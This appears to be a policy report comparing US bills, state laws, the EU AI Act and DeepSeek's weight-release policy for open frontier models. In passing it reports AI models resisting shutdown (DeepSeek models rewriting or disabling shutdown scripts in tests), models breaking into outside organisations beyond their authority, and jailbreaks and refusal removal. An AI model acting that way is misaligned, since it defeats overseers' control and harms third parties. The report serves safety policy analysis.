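The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released it on 19 November and asked for comments on the eventual text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill with safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers. According to Transformer, the proposal would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

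Government evaluators who work inside a company should know weeks in advance that the company plans to publish a model's weights, which could keep the government from finding out too late. Foreign companies are unlikely to admit such evaluators, though.

The outline would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, Transformer reports. Its drafters seem to have had in mind cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody told OpenAI's models to attack the company. The rule might not apply if a criminal downloads a model and orders it to attack a hospital, because the user intended that action. The victim would then have to rely on other law.

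Other members of Congress have considered broader liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft with a duty of care, generally a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports an October proposal to make it easier for victims to sue developers. A duty of care could encourage better testing of open weights. A court might consider it unreasonable to publish a capable model after testing only its refusals, since OpenAI and Thinking Machines have shown how to test a model that does not refuse.

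Liability has two weaknesses with downloaded models. It may be impossible to prove which model an attacker used, because the developer has no record of the requests. The damage could also exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. A developer with only $5 billion can't pay for the rest, so its expected bill is $5 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. That gives it too little financial incentive to prevent the accident. Compulsory insurance could strengthen the incentive, if insurers were willing to sell the policy, but rules on testing would still be necessary.

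### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

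Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would have to prove the danger in court before blocking a model.

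Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That is plausible, because the Commerce Department didn't have to persuade a court before it sent its letter in June. Anthropic had an interest in preventing another such letter. But a company also deserves a fair hearing before the government shuts down its main product, and the June episode gave Anthropic good reason to want one. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected policies it had openly supported since June, though it agreed to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

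The imminence requirement is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The government can wait until someone starts to misuse a hosted model and then order the company to turn it off. If the weights are open, the harm might come a year after release, from a person nobody has identified. That harm would be difficult to call imminent before publication, and after publication it would be too late to stop the model from spreading. The FRONTIER Act's wording is somewhat better, because a "present" risk could include the risk that a planned release creates.

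The proposals compare as follows. The last column gives the likely effect on a developer that wants to publish its weights:

| Proposal | Who checks the model | How the government could block it | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, plus licensed assessors at the largest companies | Emergency order from the Commerce Department | New report, but no waiting period |
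| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | By withholding approval | Publication has to wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside reviewers, and government evaluators inside companies | Emergency order | Earlier government knowledge, and possible liability |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom companies may pay | By proving an imminent risk in court | Hard to stop before harm is close |

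None of these proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which for three years would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill narrowed the override to state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Transformer reports that the new version, like the MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place.

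### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Every developer of a model above it must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a violation.

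New York passed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and later amended it to resemble California's law. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law lets the state block a release or requires an outside audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the requirement to publish a safety framework as an emerging consensus among regulators. The requirement stops a company from quietly ignoring its own promises, but a company with a vague framework could still publish a powerful model after a brief test and comply with the law.

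Incident reports are also less useful for open models, because their developers can't see how people use them. A state could help by requiring these developers to give victims and researchers a way to report harm, and to pass on the reports.

### Foreign developers and copies already in use

The FRONTIER Act applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company with American customers. But a fine could be hard to collect. If Moonshot had no property or staff in the United States, it could ignore an American order and lose only its American business. A company that earns little there may accept that loss.

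MacCarthy suggests making access to the American market conditional on safety tests for all models. This would give foreign developers some reason to cooperate and would avoid burdening only American ones. If only American developers faced the tests, Meta or Nvidia might have to delay an open model while a Chinese company published a similar one, and American customers could then switch to the less tested model. Even with this condition, the government would need China's help to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model for the rest of the world.

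Under the FRONTIER Act, an order against a model also applies to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of it, and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It would usually not bind someone who downloaded the model independently, which limits its reach over existing copies. It might bind a hosting company that has a contract with the developer, depending on how courts interpret "acts in concert".

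Even a law that applied to everyone would leave many copies of a released model. People downloaded about 410,000 copies of GLM-5.3 in one month. If they deleted 99.9% of them, about 410 would remain, and one would be enough to start the spread again. MacCarthy is right that a ban would still make a dangerous model less convenient, because ordinary companies would obey and large websites would remove it. That could stop some casual misuse, but it would do little against a criminal group or foreign government that had already saved the file.

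### Constitutional limits

American courts may treat a ban on publishing weights as a restriction on speech, a question that *Bernstein* left unsettled. If they do, a system that requires permission before publication will be the hardest to defend. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must promptly go to court and prove its case there, rather than leave the distributor to sue for permission.

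Anthropic's draft fits this rule best, since the government would have to go to court before blocking a model. The MONITOR Act's approval system could face the most serious challenge. The FRONTIER Act falls somewhere between them. It sets out criteria and deadlines, which the encryption rules of the 1990s lacked. But a developer might have to wait up to 45 days for a final order to replace the provisional one before it could seek ordinary court review, though it could challenge the law as unconstitutional at any time.

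Rules that only require disclosure are safer from legal challenge, but courts sometimes strike down laws that force companies to speak. *Congress moves at tech pace* warned that a court could strike down the July bill's federal reporting duties but keep the section overriding the states' own rules, so that neither the federal duties nor the state rules would apply.

Congress could address many of these problems with a short waiting period for the most capable open models. A developer would send the government its test results 30 days before publishing the weights, and could offer the model as a hosted service in the meantime. Officials would have to ask a court for any longer delay before the 30 days ended. This would have added 19 days to the 11 that Moonshot allowed for Kimi K3. That is a modest delay for a developer, and it would give the government a chance to act before publication,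 which neither the August framework nor the FRONTIER Act guarantees. The requirement would still apply only to developers that American law can reach.

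## The European Union's AI Act and its exemption for open models

The European Union has a binding law of the kind that Congress was still debating at the end of 2026. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under it since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Act covers developers anywhere in the world if they offer a model in the EU, which includes putting the weights on a website where Europeans can download them.

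The AI Act places lighter duties on developers of open models unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of those models have the same duties as developers of closed models, including some they can hardly carry out once the weights are public.

### What every developer must do, and what open models escape

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission draws the line at 10^23 training operations for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Many small models exceed that. The duties come mainly from Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*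 (2024) summarises:

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
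| Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure | No | No | Yes |

BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* attributes the exemption to the benefits of open models for research, innovation and transparency. Anyone who has the weights can examine the model, so there is less need for the developer to describe it. The copyright and training-data duties remain because the weights don't reveal which texts the developer used. Exempting foreign developers from appointing a representative is harder to justify, since the Commission may then have nobody in Europe to contact about a model that Europeans are using.

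To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and its weights, design and information about its use must be public. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the developer can't make money from the model. The guidelines also rule out licences that limit use to research or require very large companies to ask permission. A licence can still forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and treats everyone alike.

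Meta's Llama 3.2 doesn't qualify for the exemption, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably doesn't either, because some companies need the developer's agreement to use them. Both developers would therefore have to complete all the required paperwork even if their models posed no systemic risk.

In *Open source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 criticises the Act's definition of open source as minimal because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to rebuild the model. inno3 also warns of "open washing", in which companies advertise a model as open while restricting what people do with it. The guidelines address much of the concern about open washing, but a developer can still keep its training data secret and remain exempt.

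### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Under Article 51, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientific advisers, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model isn't that capable. The Commission's concerns include chemical and biological incidents, hacking and loss of control, according to ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026).

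Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* points out that the developer of a model in this class must meet all the duties, however open the licence. This makes sense because the exemption mostly concerns transparency. Publishing a model makes it more transparent, but doesn't reduce its ability to help someone build a weapon.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. Developers reserve computing power long before training ends, so the Commission should hear about a large model well before its release. The Act's preamble describes this notice as especially valuable for planned open-source releases, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release. The FRONTIER Act in the American Congress does not guarantee such advance notice.

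The Act describes the duties for these models in general terms. Independent experts filled in the detail in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under that chapter, signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept, assess each model for four kinds of danger (weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control) and usually bring in outside evaluators. By the time they release a model, they send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Companies that don't sign have to show another way that they comply with the Act.

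The Commission's first list of signatories to the code, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The list included no major Chinese developer, so the companies behind most of the strongest open models had not promised to follow the safety chapter, though they still have to obey the Act itself.

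### Which duties a developer can perform after publication

Developers must evaluate a model with systemic risk, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. This evaluation has to happen before developers publish the weights. They can test the model just as easily afterward, and so can anyone else, but a bad result is of little use once thousands of people have the file. The evaluation should include versions that testers have tried to make dangerous, as OpenAI's evaluation of gpt-oss did.

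The risks are much harder to reduce once a model's weights are public. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, screening requests and answers, admitting only vetted users, and holding back the weights at first. Of these, only filtering the training data still helps after the weights are published. Signatories have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, taking into account how they will release the model and whether its safeguards can withstand fine-tuning. Doing everything possible for an open model is not enough if the remaining risk is unacceptable. On a strict reading, a developer can't publish weights if the risk is acceptable only with a filter running on its own servers. This follows fairly naturally from the code, but the Act does not state it outright, and a developer could contest it.

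The developer also has to report serious incidents. The code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, but the developer of a downloaded model may never find out. The AI Office has set up a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. These tools could bring in some of the reports that developers of open weights can't make.

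The last duty, security, is mainly meant to prevent theft, so the code lets signatories stop protecting a model once its weights are public. It also exempts any model that is less capable than one people can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. Each strong open release therefore relaxes the security commitments for weaker closed models. Judging a release by its marginal risk has the same weakness, because each open release makes later ones seem less risky by comparison.

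### Enforcement since August 2026

Gao (2026) explains in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order the developer to correct a problem, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before their release.

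However, a developer that has notified the Commission and sent its report can publish the weights the same day, without waiting for approval. The Commission would have to notice the danger and act in time, and its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The 11 days that Moonshot allowed for Kimi K3 would give a team of that size very little time to test a frontier model.

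The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports that they went to more than 30 developers. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, particularly at companies that had stayed out of earlier voluntary talks or hadn't published the required summary of their training data.

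The safety questions followed the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had volunteered some documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, partly because it mainly regulates models offered on the European market and OpenAI used the main model in the Hugging Face break-in only internally. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post.

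On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls recall the strongest measure in the Act and notes that the Commission had not publicly raised it over specific incidents before. The threat is serious for OpenAI and Anthropic because they can switch off a hosted model for European customers. For an open model, a recall would affect only the developer's own copy. By early December, requests for information had been reported, but no fine or recall.

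Lawmakers have amended other parts of the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. The package postponed the rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported. It also banned, from December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The package did not change the open-source exemption or the 10^25 threshold.

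### People who modify somebody else's model

Anyone who modifies an open model substantially can also become a provider, with duties of their own. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the new provider's duties cover only the modification, and that this rule doesn't apply to the original developer. If the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission considers it the same model. Moonshot therefore couldn't have counted the training operations for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, separately from those for K3.

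If an outsider does not know how much computing power the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation than the threshold of a third of 10^25 operations. Nobel and colleagues put the cost at under $200, which would rent a chip for 100 hours at $2 an hour. If the chip performed 10^15 operations per second, it would perform 3.6 × 10^20 operations in that time, about 1/9,000 of the threshold. Someone who makes this change, the most dangerous one to an open model, will therefore almost never become a provider under the Act.

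The high threshold is still sensible. Hobbyists and small companies publish thousands of fine-tuned models, most of which change a model's style or teach it a particular subject. Requiring a risk assessment for each one would achieve little, and criminals wouldn't write one anyway. But the high threshold means the original developer has to answer for what others can easily do to its model, because nobody downstream has to.

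A developer might also try to avoid the Act by excluding the EU from its licence. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. It would have to document training it did not carry out. This should discourage European businesses from using such a model, but private users can still download the weights, whatever the licence says.

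### How to calculate the 10^25 threshold

The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more, which brings the total to six. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only these active weights count. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion weights but only 32 billion active ones.

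| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Hypothetical model | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The hypothetical model is just below the threshold, and its developer could add about 1.6 trillion tokens before crossing it. But the estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Act also counts later training and the generation of artificial training data. If these added 12%, the total would be just over 10^25 and the model would lose its exemption. A regulator who relied on the published numbers of weights and tokens would not see that the model had crossed the threshold.

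### The case against compute thresholds

Kimi K2 was trained with about a thirteenth of the computing power used for Llama 3.1 405B and did better on most tests of programming and mathematics. Yet of the two, the Act presumes systemic risk only in the Llama model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, trained with no more than about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, is also below the Act's compute threshold, so the threshold alone would not have required OpenAI to test whether the model could help with biological weapons.

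Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why the link between computing power and ability has weakened. When officials drafted the Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages, such as practice at reasoning, and from distillation, which lets them benefit from the computing power used to train a stronger model without having to use that much themselves.

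Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 paper that popularised the estimate above, published further evidence in December 2026. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is mainly about how companies could slow AI development together, but it also discloses how little computing power Anthropic's models took to train. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Three earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability because of differences in their later training.

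"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one user reported Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes later training, and another pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations. Even so, the disclosure means that California's law and the FRONTIER Act, which both start at 10^26, would miss some models that were at the frontier when Anthropic released them. The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and probably still catches most of them. It will catch fewer over time if algorithms keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations today could be matched in two years with fewer than 10^25.

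Lowering the threshold would bring in many more developers. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a proposed American threshold of 10^25 operations could raise costs for smaller companies and was about 100 times below what leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's figures suggest that the gap is often under tenfold, so Sacks overstated the problem. The AI Office's workload is a more serious concern. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, which would be three to nine models for each of the 36 staff in the office's evaluation unit.

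### Compute as a first filter

There is a good case for compute thresholds if they are used only to select models for a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this use and recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts. The figure is also cheap to calculate, and a small company can tell at once that it isn't presumed to fall under the rules for systemic risk. A test of dangerous abilities is more informative, but someone has to build the model first and then pay for the test.

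The Act mostly follows this advice. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms, whereas American officials could only raise the one in the FRONTIER Act. It can also classify a powerful model that falls below the threshold. This correction works reasonably well for a hosted model, because the provider can add filters or limit access after the Commission's decision.

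A developer that publishes the weights of a capable model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations has no duty to evaluate it for systemic risk beforehand, unless the Commission has already classified it. The Commission might classify the model a month later, but by then the developer would have lost most of its means of reducing the risk. A threshold that is an adequate first filter for hosted models can therefore be a poor one for open models of the same size.

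The EU could fix this without lowering the threshold for everyone. A developer that plans to publish the weights of a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 operations could run a short set of standard tests for biology and hacking, and notify the AI Office if the model did about as well as the leading models. Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b would have been in that range. Most models in the range would pass quickly and keep their exemption. The full duties would apply before publication to the few that did not pass.

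## DeepSeek's conditions for publishing its own weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that publishes the weights of its main models, posted a 12-page summary of how it manages dangerous capabilities. It was the first time DeepSeek had set out when it would keep a model's weights private. DeepSeek begins by reaffirming its commitment to open weights, which it credits with speeding up research and letting outsiders check how models behave. But it acknowledges growing evidence that frontier models may already be able to cause large-scale harm, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026).

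A day later the document was gone from DeepSeek's website. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) noticed the removal and relied on copies that other people had saved. Its article includes no explanation from the company. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), published on 5 December, still treated the policy as current and didn't mention the removal. By then there was no sign that DeepSeek had restored the document or explained its removal. The company may have been correcting a mistake or reconsidering the whole policy, so it is too early to treat the conditions as a firm commitment.

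### Separate decisions for hosted access and open weights

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or a few who make important decisions. Zhao (2026) explains in the Beijing News that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model, for instance because it copies itself or resists changes to its goals. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice assess the same four dangers.

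Liu (2026) explains in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to publish its weights, because its filters stay on its own servers.

For each kind of access, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Before publishing weights, they switch off the service-level safeguards and test the model again. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek does this for every model it plans to publish.

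The question about tendencies is useful for judging the risk of accidents, since a model that could deceive its users but isn't inclined to is safer than one that deceives them unprompted. It is much less useful for judging the risk of misuse of open weights, because fine-tuning can change what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss before testing it, but accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention only switching off the filters. If DeepSeek's testers leave the refusals in place, they will underestimate what an attacker could get from the model.

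An ethics committee must approve DeepSeek's riskier releases. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that test models must be independent of those that release them. This makes it harder to pressure the testers, but some of the committee members who judge their results also work on DeepSeek's products.

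### Levels L1 to L3

DeepSeek gives each model a level in each of the four areas. It compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading closed models. Cheng (2026), in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives the fullest account of the conditions:

| Level | Ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
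| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without filters, and the committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally |

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept, and the analysis estimates how close the model comes to it. At L2, the company also prefers safeguards that still work after publication and considers releasing the model in stages.

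Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that is weak in biology but excellent at hacking. On an invented scale from 0 to 100, it compares with other models as follows:

| Area | New model | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 41 | 48 | 66 | L1 |
| Hacking | 72 | 60 | 70 | L3 |

If DeepSeek averaged the two areas, the new model would score 56.5, the open model 54 and the closed model 68. The new model would look like an L2 model, and its hacking ability would get less attention than it should. Giving each area its own level prevents this. DeepSeek can't publish the model's knowledge of biology without its hacking ability, so its L3 level in hacking determines what happens to the weights.

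DeepSeek could still offer the model as a hosted service with a filter against hacking requests. To publish the weights, it would have to show that the remaining risk was safely below the red line. Otherwise, it could postpone the release, choose a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Retraining that cut the hacking score from 72 to 66 would bring the model down to L2. But this might be difficult. When Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

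### Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro

On 25 November, just over a week before DeepSeek posted the policy, Concordia AI published an evaluation of the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model, V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) says that the fee didn't depend on the results and that DeepSeek couldn't revise or veto them. METR had less freedom when it reviewed the gpt-oss tests, because OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

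Concordia compared V4 Pro with its April version, the open-weight GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in every area it tested. Under the December policy, the model would therefore probably have been L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could have published it without a red-line analysis.

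L1 means only that a stronger open model exists, not that V4 Pro is harmless. Concordia found that V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws, though it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. The model also beat human scores on some biology tests and might help users work out why a laboratory experiment had failed, a task that was the main weakness of the modified gpt-oss in 2025.

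The results also depended heavily on the guardrails, the extra safeguards around the model:

- In tests of whether the model would accept being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.
- Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its resistance to attack by 18 to 47 points, and by the most in biology.

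Guardrails therefore made the biggest difference in the area where misuse could do the most harm, and people who download the weights can run the model without them. Even the figures without guardrails may overstate the model's safety, because Concordia tested it through an interface and an attacker could fine-tune it. The American research group FAR.AI had also found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards "brittle" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

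The shutdown figures are less certain, since the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested. But Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money from DeepSeek, found similar behaviour in a smaller model, V4.1 Flash. When warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

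Advice to users can reduce the risk of losing control of an open model much more than the risk of deliberate misuse. Most people who run a downloaded model want to be able to turn it off, so they have good reason to add an instruction like Fangcun's, whereas someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to add a filter against hacking. DeepSeek could put such advice in the model card, the description it promises to publish with each model.

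### A standard that rises with each release

L1 and L2 depend on what other developers have already published, so a model's level can fall even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose DeepSeek holds back the hypothetical model above, which scored 72 in hacking, while its competitors continue to improve:

| Month | Strongest open model | Leading closed model | Level of the unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
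| December | 60 | 70 | L3 |
| April | 68 | 80 | L2 |
| August | 75 | 90 | L1 |

In December, DeepSeek could publish its weights only if it documented a safety margin. By August it could skip the red-line analysis, though the model would be just as useful to a hacker as before. Meanwhile, the strongest open model had improved by 15 points, perhaps through several releases that each added little marginal risk.

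In July 2026, a model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been well ahead of the best open model, so DeepSeek's rules would have required a red-line analysis. After Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, the same model could have qualified as L1.

DeepSeek could reply that withholding a model protects no one once people can download a stronger one for free. An attacker would use the stronger model, while DeepSeek's customers would lose a useful product. This argument is mostly right for a single company deciding about a single model. It also explains why L1 is easy to pass, since a strict review of every weaker model would cost a lot and prevent little harm.

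However, the argument assumes that attackers can use the stronger model as easily as the weaker one. Kimi K3 needs far more hardware than gpt-oss-120b, and in UK AISI's tests an earlier V4 Pro was much cheaper to run than the more capable GLM-5.2. A slightly weaker but far cheaper model could let many more people attempt an attack, and DeepSeek's levels, which compare ability, don't account for cost. It would be better to compare a new model with both the strongest open model overall and the strongest one that runs on similar hardware.

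The argument that holding back alone would achieve little also fails when every developer uses it. DeepSeek can cite Moonshot's last model to justify publishing a slightly stronger one, and Moonshot can then do the same with DeepSeek's. Each is right about the effect of holding back alone, but together they could delay the public release of dangerous abilities.

### What fixed red lines can and cannot do

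A red line is meant to stay fixed when competitors publish better models. DeepSeek's red lines draw on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Guancha reports that DeepSeek has five across the four areas, and that each takes account of where people use the model, who might cause harm and what the model enables them to do. For example, one might rule out a downloadable model that gives a person without scientific training enough help to make a known virus. Because Concordia helped write the framework and also earns money from testing models, DeepSeek should use other outside evaluators too.

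If the red line for hacking were at 80 on the invented scale, the hypothetical model would be 8 points below it in both December and August. A company that required a 10-point margin would have to hold the model back both times. A series of releases could not get past the line just because each one looked small, since every review would measure the distance to the same point.

DeepSeek requires the analysis only at L2 and L3. Once another company publishes a stronger model, even one that has crossed a red line, DeepSeek can publish a slightly weaker one as L1 without the analysis. The fixed standard therefore stops applying when open models as a group may have become too dangerous.

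DeepSeek's risk estimates partly address this. According to Cheng, they include both a release's cumulative contribution and the amount it adds alone, along with the severity, likelihood and uncertainty of each harm. But no condition at L1 appears to depend on the cumulative figure. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring a short red-line analysis whenever cumulative risk grows by a set amount, whatever the model's level. Even if DeepSeek then decided withholding the model was pointless, it could warn defenders and the government that open models had crossed a red line.

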